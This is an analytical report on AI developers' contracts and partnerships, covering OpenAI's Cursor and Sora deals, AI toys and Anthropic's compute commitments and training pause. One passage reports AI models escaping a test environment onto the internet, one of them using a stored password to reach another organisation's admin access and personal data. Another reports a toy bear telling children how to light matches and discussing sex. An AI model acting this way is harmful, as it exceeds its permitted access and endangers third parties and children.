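Anthropic never said it cut Windsurf's access for safety reasons. Outsiders who heard only the spokesperson's explanation would have thought the main reason was scarce capacity, and they learned otherwise because Kaplan spoke frankly on stage. OpenAI's explanation is harder to classify. A ban on distillation protects a developer's business, even though it appears in the same terms of service as bans on harmful use. But Astra's ability to attack computer systems is a safety matter, and OpenAI had reason to care which company gave others access to it and whether that company would catch misuse.

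*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, interprets the decision as a competitive move that removed a rival way of reaching OpenAI's models and strengthened Codex. Customers could still use those models in Cursor with their own API keys, which supports this interpretation to some extent, because OpenAI would have had reason to block that route too if it feared that SpaceX would collect its models' answers. OpenAI could reply that each key belongs to a customer who has accepted its terms and whose account it can close, whereas under a bulk contract it depends on SpaceX to police thousands of users.

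Other facts favour OpenAI's account. Musk had admitted the earlier breach in court, OpenAI gave the maximum notice, and it restored access, including to its best model, after obtaining new protections. A company that only wanted to help Codex would have had little reason to restore access. But money could also explain the reversal. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned share sale and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Neither guess is confirmed. On the public evidence, distrust of SpaceX was probably a real motive, but outsiders can't tell how much competition added to it.

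Private records could settle more of this, especially any that show whether OpenAI asked SpaceX for the December protections before it gave notice in August. OpenAI's stated reason would be much more convincing if SpaceX refused them, and much less convincing if OpenAI never asked. Usage logs could show whether anyone had been gathering answers through Cursor on the scale that distillation needs, and internal messages could show whether the Codex sales team took part in the decision. Regulators and courts can demand such records. Judge Lin, for example, used private emails to test the government's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Customers usually can't see such records without suing.

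A developer that imposes a restriction on itself as well as its customers is unlikely to be using it against a competitor, and outsiders can check whether it has done so without private records. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up its own launch as well as its customers' plans, and when Anthropic switched off Fable, it lost the use of its own product. OpenAI's notice to Cursor, by contrast, left Codex untouched. A restriction on one customer isn't necessarily aimed at a competitor, though, because the danger can come from that customer's conduct, and a developer that finds a customer misusing a model should be able to cut off that customer alone.

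A contract could use this distinction by allowing immediate suspension for a documented safety problem and requiring, say, six months' notice for any other reason. Developers would then be tempted to call commercial decisions safety decisions, so an auditor acceptable to both sides would need to review the evidence in confidence. A six-month notice period alone would have been enough for a customer in Windsurf's position, since OpenAI's purchase fell through within weeks.

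## Disney, Mattel and FoloToy: consumer partnerships with OpenAI

Cursor's contract gave it 76 days to prepare for losing OpenAI's models. Disney learned that OpenAI was closing Sora, the video service at the centre of their partnership, half an hour after the two companies' teams had met to work on it. Disney had announced that partnership before it had a final contract, and the toymaker Mattel had announced its own before it had chosen a product. FoloToy, a much smaller toy company, sold an AI teddy bear, and a consumer group then published what the bear would talk about.

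### Disney's licence for Sora

OpenAI's Sora made short videos from written prompts. On December 11, 2025, The Walt Disney Company (2025) announced a three-year licence that would let Sora's users put more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters into their videos, starting in early 2026. Disney would show a selection of these videos on its streaming service, Disney+. It would also use OpenAI's models in its own products, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price.

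Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that only the first year of the deal was exclusive, according to Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025). After that, Disney could license its characters to other AI developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. Disney's return would therefore have depended more on OpenAI's share price than on Sora's popularity.

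The licence did not cover actors' voices or likenesses. Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025) recounts that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had protested when Sora 2 launched, and that the app had reproduced the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Users could make stills and short clips, but not long videos. Disney also wrote a "voluminous brand appendix" of uses it did not want near its characters, and a joint steering committee was to monitor users' creations for violations, according to Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* (2025). The committee could compare a video with this list, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI never had anything as usable for their "appropriate safety guardrails". However, the list was private and mainly protected the brand.

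The terms that protected users were vaguer. OpenAI committed to "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls across the service" without specifying any ages or controls. Its rules for Sora were also still changing. In October it had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter complained, and it had tightened its rules on voices and likenesses after the Cranston episode. Iger nevertheless promised "a safe environment" for consumers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*). His promise depended on controls that OpenAI would write and run, for a product nobody had yet used with Disney's characters.

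### How the Disney deal ended

The December press release says the companies had "reached" an agreement. Further down, it makes the transaction "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements" and to board approvals, and it lists failure to sign those agreements among the risks. Five days later, Storyboard18 wrote that the companies had signed.

On Monday, March 23, 2026, teams from Disney and OpenAI met to work on a Sora project. Thirty minutes after the meeting, Disney's team heard that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to CGTN (2026), whose unnamed source called it "a big rug-pull". OpenAI announced the decision publicly the next day, a day after publishing a post on Sora's safety standards. Sora used a lot of computing power, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding tools and corporate customers before a possible share sale.

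The deal had never closed, and no money had changed hands. 404 Media reports that Disney had not yet let anyone make anything with its characters. It says Disney ended the deal, but CGTN's account, in which Disney was surprised, fits OpenAI's own announcement better. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, thinks the investment deal probably never reached final agreed terms.

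Neither Disney nor OpenAI is known to have blamed safety for the end of the deal. The steering committee and the brand appendix, the deal's most carefully designed safety terms, were never used to judge a video. Disney probably had little to claim in court, because Schwartz and Scott's remedy for wasted spending is aimed at a partner that strategically holds back its own investment, whereas OpenAI closed the product for everyone. By leaving, OpenAI gave up a $1 billion investment.

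In November 2026 Disney announced a multi-year partnership with Adobe, the design software company. Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, reports that Adobe's Firefly Foundry will build models trained on Disney's characters, settings and visual styles, and that Disney's theme-park researchers already use one to turn sketches into images. When Disney's own designers make the images, Disney can reject a bad one before the public sees it, whereas under the Sora licence users would have made the images and the committee would have looked for violations afterwards.

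### Mattel's partnership without a product

Mattel announced its "strategic collaboration" with OpenAI in June 2025 and expected to announce a first product later that year, but didn't say what it would be. According to Superinteressante's *Mattel fará brinquedos em parceria com a OpenAI, dona do ChatGPT* (2025), the companies had been talking since late 2024, but Mattel hadn't decided on a brand or whether to make a toy or a "digital experience". Executives told Fortune (2025) that the work might lead to digital assistants based on Mattel's characters, or to more interactive versions of Uno and the Magic 8 Ball.

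On safety, Mattel promised only that both companies would "emphasize safety, privacy, and security", and it announced no tests or age limit. It could carry out one part of the deal immediately, the use of ChatGPT Enterprise by its staff, because that did not depend on any rule about children. According to OpenAI, Mattel was already deploying the software. The deal did not license Mattel's brands to OpenAI.

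In December Mattel confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that no product from the partnership would appear that year. It repeated that its first product would be for "older customers and families", noting that OpenAI's developer interface supports only people aged 13 and over. The partnership's clearest child-safety rule was therefore OpenAI's, and it excluded most of the children who play with Mattel's toys.

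The child-advocacy group Fairplay took the delay as a response to its campaign. Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) thanks Mattel for having "heard the concerns" and urges it to make the delay permanent. Mattel did not give that reason, and the product may just not have been ready.

In January 2026, a California state senator wrote to Mattel and OpenAI that any product they make must avoid the failures found in other AI toys (California State Senate, 2026). The letter also describes the senator's bill for a four-year moratorium on selling or developing toys with built-in chatbots. Mattel has since given no public sign of launching a product on OpenAI's technology. *Mattel Q3 Sales Climb as Hot Wheels, KPop Demon Hunters Deliver* (Zahn, 2026) attributes the higher sales Mattel reported in November 2026 to those two lines.

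### FoloToy and the test of a teddy bear

FoloToy sold Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, tested Kumma and other AI toys for its November 2025 toy-safety report. Its researchers talked to the toys as a user would, in both short exchanges and conversations of up to an hour. They asked about dangerous household objects and sex, and examined privacy, parental controls and how the toys encouraged a child to keep playing.

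Kumma did worst. It told the researchers where to find knives and matches and how to light a match. It also discussed sexual fetishes in detail and brought up sexual subjects the researchers had not mentioned. Its safeguards weakened as conversations got longer. Futurism lists the same kinds of answers among the failures of AI toys on the market. The California letter cites a later report, hosted by PIRG's parent network, which found that some toys misled parents about how much their children used them.

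OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its products off sale for a safety review. By the end of November the bear was back on sale. FoloToy said it had strengthened the safeguards, but parents had only the company's word that the review had fixed the problem. Reporters found newer OpenAI models among the bear's settings.

PIRG needed only the toy and some patience to test the bear. It didn't need permission, a contract, access to the model or a seat on a committee. The bear broke OpenAI's existing policies, but OpenAI acted only after PIRG had published the bear's answers. If Mattel described the age limit correctly, a bear for young children should not have been using OpenAI's interface.

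Test conversations are much better at finding a fault than at showing there is none. Suppose a toy gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a hundred. A tester who holds 20 conversations has an 82% chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 20), and would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. If families hold 100,000 conversations a month, children will hear the dangerous answer about 1,000 times. A clean result also applies only to the model the toy used that day, which the maker can replace through a software update.

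PIRG tested what the bear would say, not how often children would hear it, and small children are unlikely to ask a bear about fetishes. But a five-year-old might well ask about matches, so rarity is a poor defence of the bear's answers on that subject.

### What each had committed before the rules were known

| | Disney | Mattel | FoloToy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised in public | Named characters, a start date, videos on Disney+, a $1 billion investment | A first product, unnamed, to be announced in 2025 | A finished toy on sale |
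| Spent | Staff time, but none of the $1 billion | Office software, and undisclosed development work | The cost of designing, making and selling the bear |
| Safety rules known at that point | A private list of barred uses, with no published age rule | OpenAI's minimum age of 13 | OpenAI's general policies, which OpenAI had not enforced against the bear |
| Outcome | OpenAI closed Sora before launch | No known launch | Suspension, then return to sale |

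FoloToy had spent the most in proportion to its size, and Disney had promised the most. A promise can bind a company as tightly as spending does. In the earlier example, backing out publicly would cost a firm that had finished its integration $7 million. A firm that has announced the product but spent nothing faces the same cost, so the most it would pay for access rises from $15 million to $22 million. At $22 million, it loses $7 million whether it goes ahead or backs out. The full $10 million of integration work raised the limit only to $21 million.

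The same applies to safety terms. With the price at 8, the rule requiring human review lowers the product's value by 12. A firm that has announced nothing drops the project and loses nothing, but one that has made an announcement builds the product anyway and loses 5, because backing out would cost 7.

The business would also drop the project if it lost less than 5 by backing out, so the specificity of the announcement matters. Mattel had named no toy, and missing its date led to an awkward news story. Disney had named Mickey Mouse and early 2026, and its chief executive had vouched for safety on television. Had OpenAI offered weak age controls in February, Disney would have found it hard to walk away. Because the companies announced jointly, retreating would embarrass OpenAI too, but it retreated anyway.

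One safety advantage of announcing early is that outsiders can raise concerns before any child has the product. Fairplay and the California senator could question Mattel about a toy that did not exist yet, but nobody had comparable reason to question FoloToy until its bear was on the market.

Mattel could also wait more easily because it had Hot Wheels and Uno to sell at Christmas, whereas a company whose business is talking toys earns nothing from a toy it holds back. Mattel also dealt with OpenAI's executives before it had a design, while a small developer can usually sign up under standard terms, connect its product and start selling. OpenAI may then first hear how the product behaves from a complaint. Suspending one developer after a scandal is cheaper for OpenAI than inspecting thousands of products beforehand.

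That approach lets small companies into the market, but it leaves their first customers to test the products. Anthropic approves security vendors' products one at a time, which shows that a developer can review products in advance when it thinks the danger justifies the expense. Toys for young children seem a good candidate for such review, given that PIRG found Kumma's faults by talking to it. Testing before sale would delay a company like FoloToy by some weeks and require it to pay a fee, and it might deter a few makers.

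Suspending a toymaker's access also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. When OpenAI cuts off a toymaker, the toys already sold lose their model and stay silent unless the toymaker connects them to another one.

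## Anthropic's compute contracts: the developer as the bound party

Toymakers, coding-tool companies and defence contractors all spent money on a model before its developer or a government changed the terms. Anthropic makes the early commitment when it buys computing power. It has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over many years and must pay most of it even if it doesn't use what it ordered, while most of its own customers can leave at short notice. The figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, which it filed publicly on October 26, 2026, and amended on November 2.

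### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story, gives the terms for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom. The figure for SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, is the later one from the October filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

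| Supplier | Amount | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Owed regardless of use, unless Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
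| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice, as of September |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Neither side can cancel except after a default |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay commitments, which protect the suppliers from hold-up. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Amazon has built a data-centre campus called Rainier dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. Without a guaranteed minimum, Anthropic could have demanded a lower price once the campus was built. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that the suppliers still carry the risk that building and delivering the capacity will cost more than they expect.

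SpaceX accepted a much looser arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that, in the first version, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's capacity is spread across two computing clusters, and SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model on one of them. If SpaceX ended the deal to take that cluster back for Grok, Anthropic would have 90 days to find a replacement.

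### Why the totals differ

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in October, so journalists added up the contracts it had named and got different totals. Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* put the total at about $637 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated roughly $800 billion.

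The differences come mostly from what each total includes. The table shows sums that reproduce the published figures.

| Total | What adds up to it |
|---|---|
| $518 billion (September) | Google 111.1, Amazon 110, Microsoft 31.4, Broadcom 161.2, SpaceXAI 84.5 (the amount at that time), chip supplier AMD 20 |
| $475 billion (October) | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI 389.9, smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda 86 |
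| $637 billion (October) | The $475 billion, plus the Broadcom leases at 161.2 |
| $750 billion (October) | The $475 billion, plus leases at 125.2 and reserved capacity at 150 |
| $807 billion (October) | The $637 billion, plus AMD at 20 and reserved capacity at 150 |

Two items in the table need explaining. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune story, puts the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. The $161.2 billion is probably the same leases with interest. UA.News also reports that Anthropic had reserved a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. The last two sums are reconstructed, but they come within about a billion dollars of the published totals, so they are probably right.

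The November amendment gave Anthropic's own figure, $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that this leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. These arrangements seem to be the reserved capacity that the press had counted. Without that capacity, MarketWatch's total would have been $657 billion, about $238 billion below Anthropic's. The difference presumably comes from contracts that Anthropic had not named in October or that it signed later.

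The totals combine firm commitments with less certain ones. In September Anthropic described about 80% of the $518 billion, the share that excludes SpaceXAI and AMD, as non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the November total comes from arrangements that Anthropic or its suppliers may still be able to end, or that depend on conditions not yet met. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, is the better measure of what binds Anthropic.

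### Amazon's investment in stages

Anthropic's minimum payments are fixed, but much of its suppliers' investment in Anthropic depends on later events. Under the April 2026 terms described in InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon would invest $5 billion on top of its earlier $8 billion, and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

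By the time of the prospectus, Amazon had paid $13 billion. Mint describes the remaining $20 billion as an option that Amazon holds. If that is right, Amazon can decline to invest it even if Anthropic reaches every milestone.

Amazon has separately agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, which it releases in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. These are true milestone conditions, and the disclosed targets concern capacity, not safety. A pause in training need not delay an instalment, because Amazon can keep delivering machines during the pause. But a developer that slowed its expansion because of a safety problem would receive the money later and still owe its minimum payments.

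If Amazon invests the full amount, its total will be $48 billion, or 44% of the minimum Anthropic must spend with it. Some of that money is effectively a discount paid in advance, although Amazon expects a return on it. Amazon has little formal control. Its stake can't exceed 12%, according to the filing. Its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or right to send an observer, so it can't vote on whether Anthropic releases a model. It could still apply pressure as a supplier and reseller.

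Other suppliers have made similar arrangements. Microsoft and Nvidia announced up to $15 billion of investment in November 2025, on the same day that Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. UA.News lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom and $20 billion from Google. This financing makes the purchases easier to afford, but a supplier that loses confidence in Anthropic could hold back new money while still collecting what Anthropic owes.

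### Customers who can leave

Kahn contrasts these contracts with Anthropic's contracts with its customers. Business customers who pay by use supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic told investors that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. That is less than a sixth of the $69.8 billion due to its suppliers in the year from September 30.

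Much of the revenue also depends on a few companies. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds accounted for 48% of revenue in the first half, or about $7.8 billion. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus, five customers supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. The two figures overlap if any of the five are cloud resellers.

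The three cloud companies are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, resellers and competitors, and Anthropic warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If Google promoted its Gemini models over Claude on its cloud, Anthropic would lose sales there and still owe Google the full $111.1 billion. Anthropic has limited this danger by running Claude on chips from several suppliers, with its own software to distribute the work among them, but that helps only if it can also sell through another company.

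In practice, customers have stayed and spent more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Many of them have presumably done integration work that makes leaving expensive even without a contract. But almost everyone was buying more AI that year, so the figure can't show how many customers would remain if a competitor released a clearly better model while Anthropic was paused.

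To narrow the mismatch, Anthropic offers businesses a lower price per token if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. This passes some of its take-or-pay risk on to customers. A customer that accepts takes on a fixed bill and should ask whether the safety terms are fixed for the same period.

### One monthly bill against revenue

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, expected in December 2026. That bill alone equals about 80% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, which was $3.85 billion ($11.56 billion for the quarter).

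Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. It reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $5.65 billion a month, and the same SpaceXAI bill would take 55% of that. However, Anthropic owes all its computing suppliers a total of $69.8 billion over the following year, which averages $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than it was earning. Without further growth, it would spend all its revenue on computing and have to pay its staff from savings.

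SpaceXAI's monthly bill is the largest but also the easiest to stop. If Anthropic gave notice after December, it would owe about $9.3 billion for the final 90 days, a small part of the $120.5 billion in the table. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, spread evenly over their terms, total about $2.6 billion a month, less than SpaceXAI's bill. Anthropic can't stop any of them by giving notice.

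### The training pause in the filing

Anthropic disclosed in the risk factors section of its prospectus that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the delay affected pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and its other intellectual property. Such protection serves the public as well as Anthropic's business, because a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards.

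The filing also describes a separate failure, in which Anthropic and an outside partner mistakenly left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet, and four AI models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and then reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic notified those affected, suspended some of its pre-release security tests, and paused the riskier environments it uses for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

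Anthropic warned investors that pauses like these could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It is harder to determine how much the fixed contracts add to that harm.

A developer with take-or-pay contracts owes the same amount whether or not it trains, while one that rents computers by the hour saves money when it stops. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least two thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If the same share applies to the $5.8 billion a month now falling due, stopping all of that work for a month would leave about $3.9 billion of capacity without its planned use. The pause in the filing involved far less, since Anthropic held back one model and could continue its other research.

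The capacity also has other uses. Anthropic manages its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and told investors that customers have consistently wanted more than it can supply. In the first half it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. A machine moved from training to serving customers could therefore earn far more than it costs, as long as customers are waiting. A month's pause in training may even have raised revenue slightly. The loss would come later, when the new model reached the market a month late.

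Withdrawing a model that customers already use would cost more, because revenue would stop at once. Some of the freed machines could go back to research, and customers might accept an older model, as many did in June when Anthropic switched off Fable. The fixed bill would be hardest to cover if a safety problem kept Anthropic from both training and selling its newest models.

### Pausing alone or with everyone

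In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors pressed ahead. According to R&D World, the company wrote in June that the world would benefit from a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. The prospectus also leaves slowing down to the industry as a whole, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* finds that Anthropic will take one step on its own, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

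The dates of Anthropic's computing contracts don't suggest that they forced it to give up its pledge. It made the Azure commitment in November 2025, when the pledge was still in force, but its far larger deals with Google, Amazon and SpaceX date from April 2026 or later, after it had given up the pledge. The contracts still make it harder to return to the pledge. With $681.6 billion of firm obligations, Anthropic has a stronger reason than before to keep releasing models, and the investors who bought its shares in November knew about the obligations.

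thezvi also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, the core of the business plan. By this account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A long pause in research would therefore threaten more than one product launch. On the other side, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That gives directors some legal room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. It gives them no defence against Amazon or Google, which are owed their minimum whatever the board decides.

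An industry-wide pause would remove the main drawback of stopping, which is losing ground to rivals, but it could make the fixed contracts more expensive. If Anthropic alone stopped training, other developers would be eager to take the spare machines, and its suppliers might agree to release it from some payments. If every developer stopped training at once, few would want them. Serving customers would still use part of the capacity, but all the capacity bought for training would need a new use at the same time. A government or industry body that wanted to make a joint pause workable would need to consider these contracts as well as the models.

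Suppliers and developers could provide for safety pauses in their contracts. For example, Anthropic and a supplier could agree to lower Anthropic's minimum, or give it more time to use the capacity, during a pause that an independent auditor has confirmed is for safety reasons. The disclosed exits from the Amazon and Microsoft contracts depend on a breach by the supplier, so a safety pause by Anthropic would not trigger them.

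Suppliers would charge for that flexibility, and Anthropic's third-quarter results give some idea of the price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs considerably more than capacity under multi-year deals, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for the company's donation programme. A developer that kept all its computing flexible so that it could pause cheaply would pay more every month, including months when it had no reason to pause.

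### Can Anthropic afford to stop?

Anthropic can pay for its compute contracts for a while. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the November share sale and private placements raised more than $107 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for $79.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and the planned private placements add $26 billion. Together with its cash and investments, this gives Anthropic about $237 billion before fees and spending since September.

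If a pause stopped Anthropic's growth completely, its revenue would stay at the third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year. The company would owe suppliers $69.8 billion in the first year, and its other costs would be about $23 billion, judging by the third quarter and leaving out the donation charge. The shortfall would be roughly $25 billion, or a tenth of what it has, so even a full year without growth would not put the company in danger.

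Several such years would exhaust Anthropic's money around the autumn of 2030, because the contracts grow. Anthropic expects $447.5 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages $116 billion a year, and the annual shortfall would rise to about $71 billion. If customers also moved a third of their spending to competitors, the money would run out about a year earlier. Anthropic would act long before then by cancelling what it can, borrowing or selling more shares, although investors would probably pay much less for shares in a company that had stopped growing.

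Anthropic could also ask to renegotiate. Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly rewritten their agreement without going to court, and Anthropic's suppliers have reasons to be flexible. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that would lose value if they pushed it into a crisis, and all three cloud companies earn money from reselling Claude. The Broadcom leases would be harder to change because they cover specific equipment and neither side can cancel them.

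A supplier that agreed to lower a minimum would want something in return, such as cheaper shares or better terms for reselling Claude. How much it could demand would depend on the market. While other developers are short of computing, Amazon can release Anthropic from some capacity and sell it elsewhere at little loss. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would need the relief most, and Amazon would have the strongest reason to insist on compensation.

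## Standard customer contracts and the EU AI Act

Anthropic negotiated its computing contracts with a handful of large suppliers, but most businesses that buy access to Claude or to OpenAI's models don't negotiate theirs. Two lawyers wrote in late 2024 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that small users get off-the-shelf agreements, larger ones get enterprise versions, and only the largest customers negotiate, generally paying more for better protection. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has added some terms that neither side can negotiate away, but those for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

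### Two standard contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's current *Services Agreement* took effect on January 1, 2026. An earlier version took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. In ConductAtlas's record, the 2026 version has the same clauses on refunds, minimum commitments, liability and leaving the agreement as the 2025 version. The federal edition, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, also repeats most of the 2025 wording, so the 2025 version is still a good guide to the other clauses.

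| Clause | OpenAI, May 2025 text | Anthropic, June 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to terms and usage policy | 30 days' notice of changes OpenAI considers material; signed order forms keep the old terms | 30 days after posting |
| List prices | Change 14 days after posting | Change 30 days after posting |
| Grounds for suspension | Law, a customer's breach, or a security emergency | Similar, plus a material rise in Anthropic's costs or the loss of one of its vendors |
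| Model retirement | Separate policy: six months' notice, or three for specialised models | No clause |
| Warranty of the service | It will match its documentation | None |
| Liability cap | Fees from the previous 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities | Fees from the previous 12 months, with no cap for indemnities |
| Lawsuits the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
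| Lawsuits the customer covers | Those related to its application, its content or its breach | Those related to its data or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules |
| Audit | A copy of the latest security audit, once a year on request | No clause |
| Customer's right to leave | After a breach or OpenAI's insolvency, or briefly after a cut in functionality or security | At any time, with notice |

The contracts differ most in how they handle rule changes. Anthropic's changes apply to every standard customer after 30 days. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer with an order form signed by both companies keeps the policies in force on the day of signing, unless the law requires a change. A firm that signed in early 2026 would have kept the version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect on October 29, 2025. A customer that orders through an automated web page doesn't get this protection.

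The firm also loses this protection over time. Newer terms apply to any service or feature that OpenAI launches after the contract is signed, once the customer first uses it, and this probably includes new models. As OpenAI retires the models the firm started with, the firm has to move to models covered by the newer terms.

A customer that dislikes an update may stop using the service, but it still owes any minimum it has promised to buy. The termination clause lets it end the agreement only if the other side becomes insolvent or fails to cure a breach.

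Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which suits a business that pays by use. But Anthropic may suspend their service if one of its own vendors stops supplying Anthropic, for example in a dispute with a cloud supplier, and it would owe them nothing for the interruption.

### What is left of a claim for breach

In the earlier example, a developer that cut off the firm in breach owed the firm $13 million in expectation damages. The standard contracts remove most of this. Both exclude lost profits, and Anthropic's also excludes the cost of buying a substitute. Any remaining damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At $8 million a year, that limit is $8 million after a full year but only about $670,000 after one month. The firm therefore has the least protection just after it has spent $10 million on integration.

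OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a customer might recover more if OpenAI cut it off in deliberate breach of contract. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, though California law, which governs most of these contracts, restricts how far a company can escape liability for deliberate harm.

Customers also get little information that would help them prove a breach of contract. The audits that OpenAI shares cover its security controls, not the behaviour of its models. Neither contract requires the developer to tell customers when it discovers a dangerous fault in a model. In Europe, however, data protection law requires a supplier to report a personal data breach to its customer without undue delay.

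### Buying through a cloud company

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure with its own retirement rules. It promises to keep a generally available version for at least 12 months, after which existing customers may use it for another six. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a model. A firm that adopts a model in its tenth month on Azure can count on eight more months. If it buys from OpenAI directly, it can count on six more months at any point until OpenAI announces a retirement.

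Microsoft may also replace the model itself. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* records that Azure began automatically upgrading standard deployments of GPT-4o on March 9, 2026, three weeks before retiring them. Other kinds of deployment had until October. A firm that ignored the notices could have ended up answering its customers with a model it had never tested.

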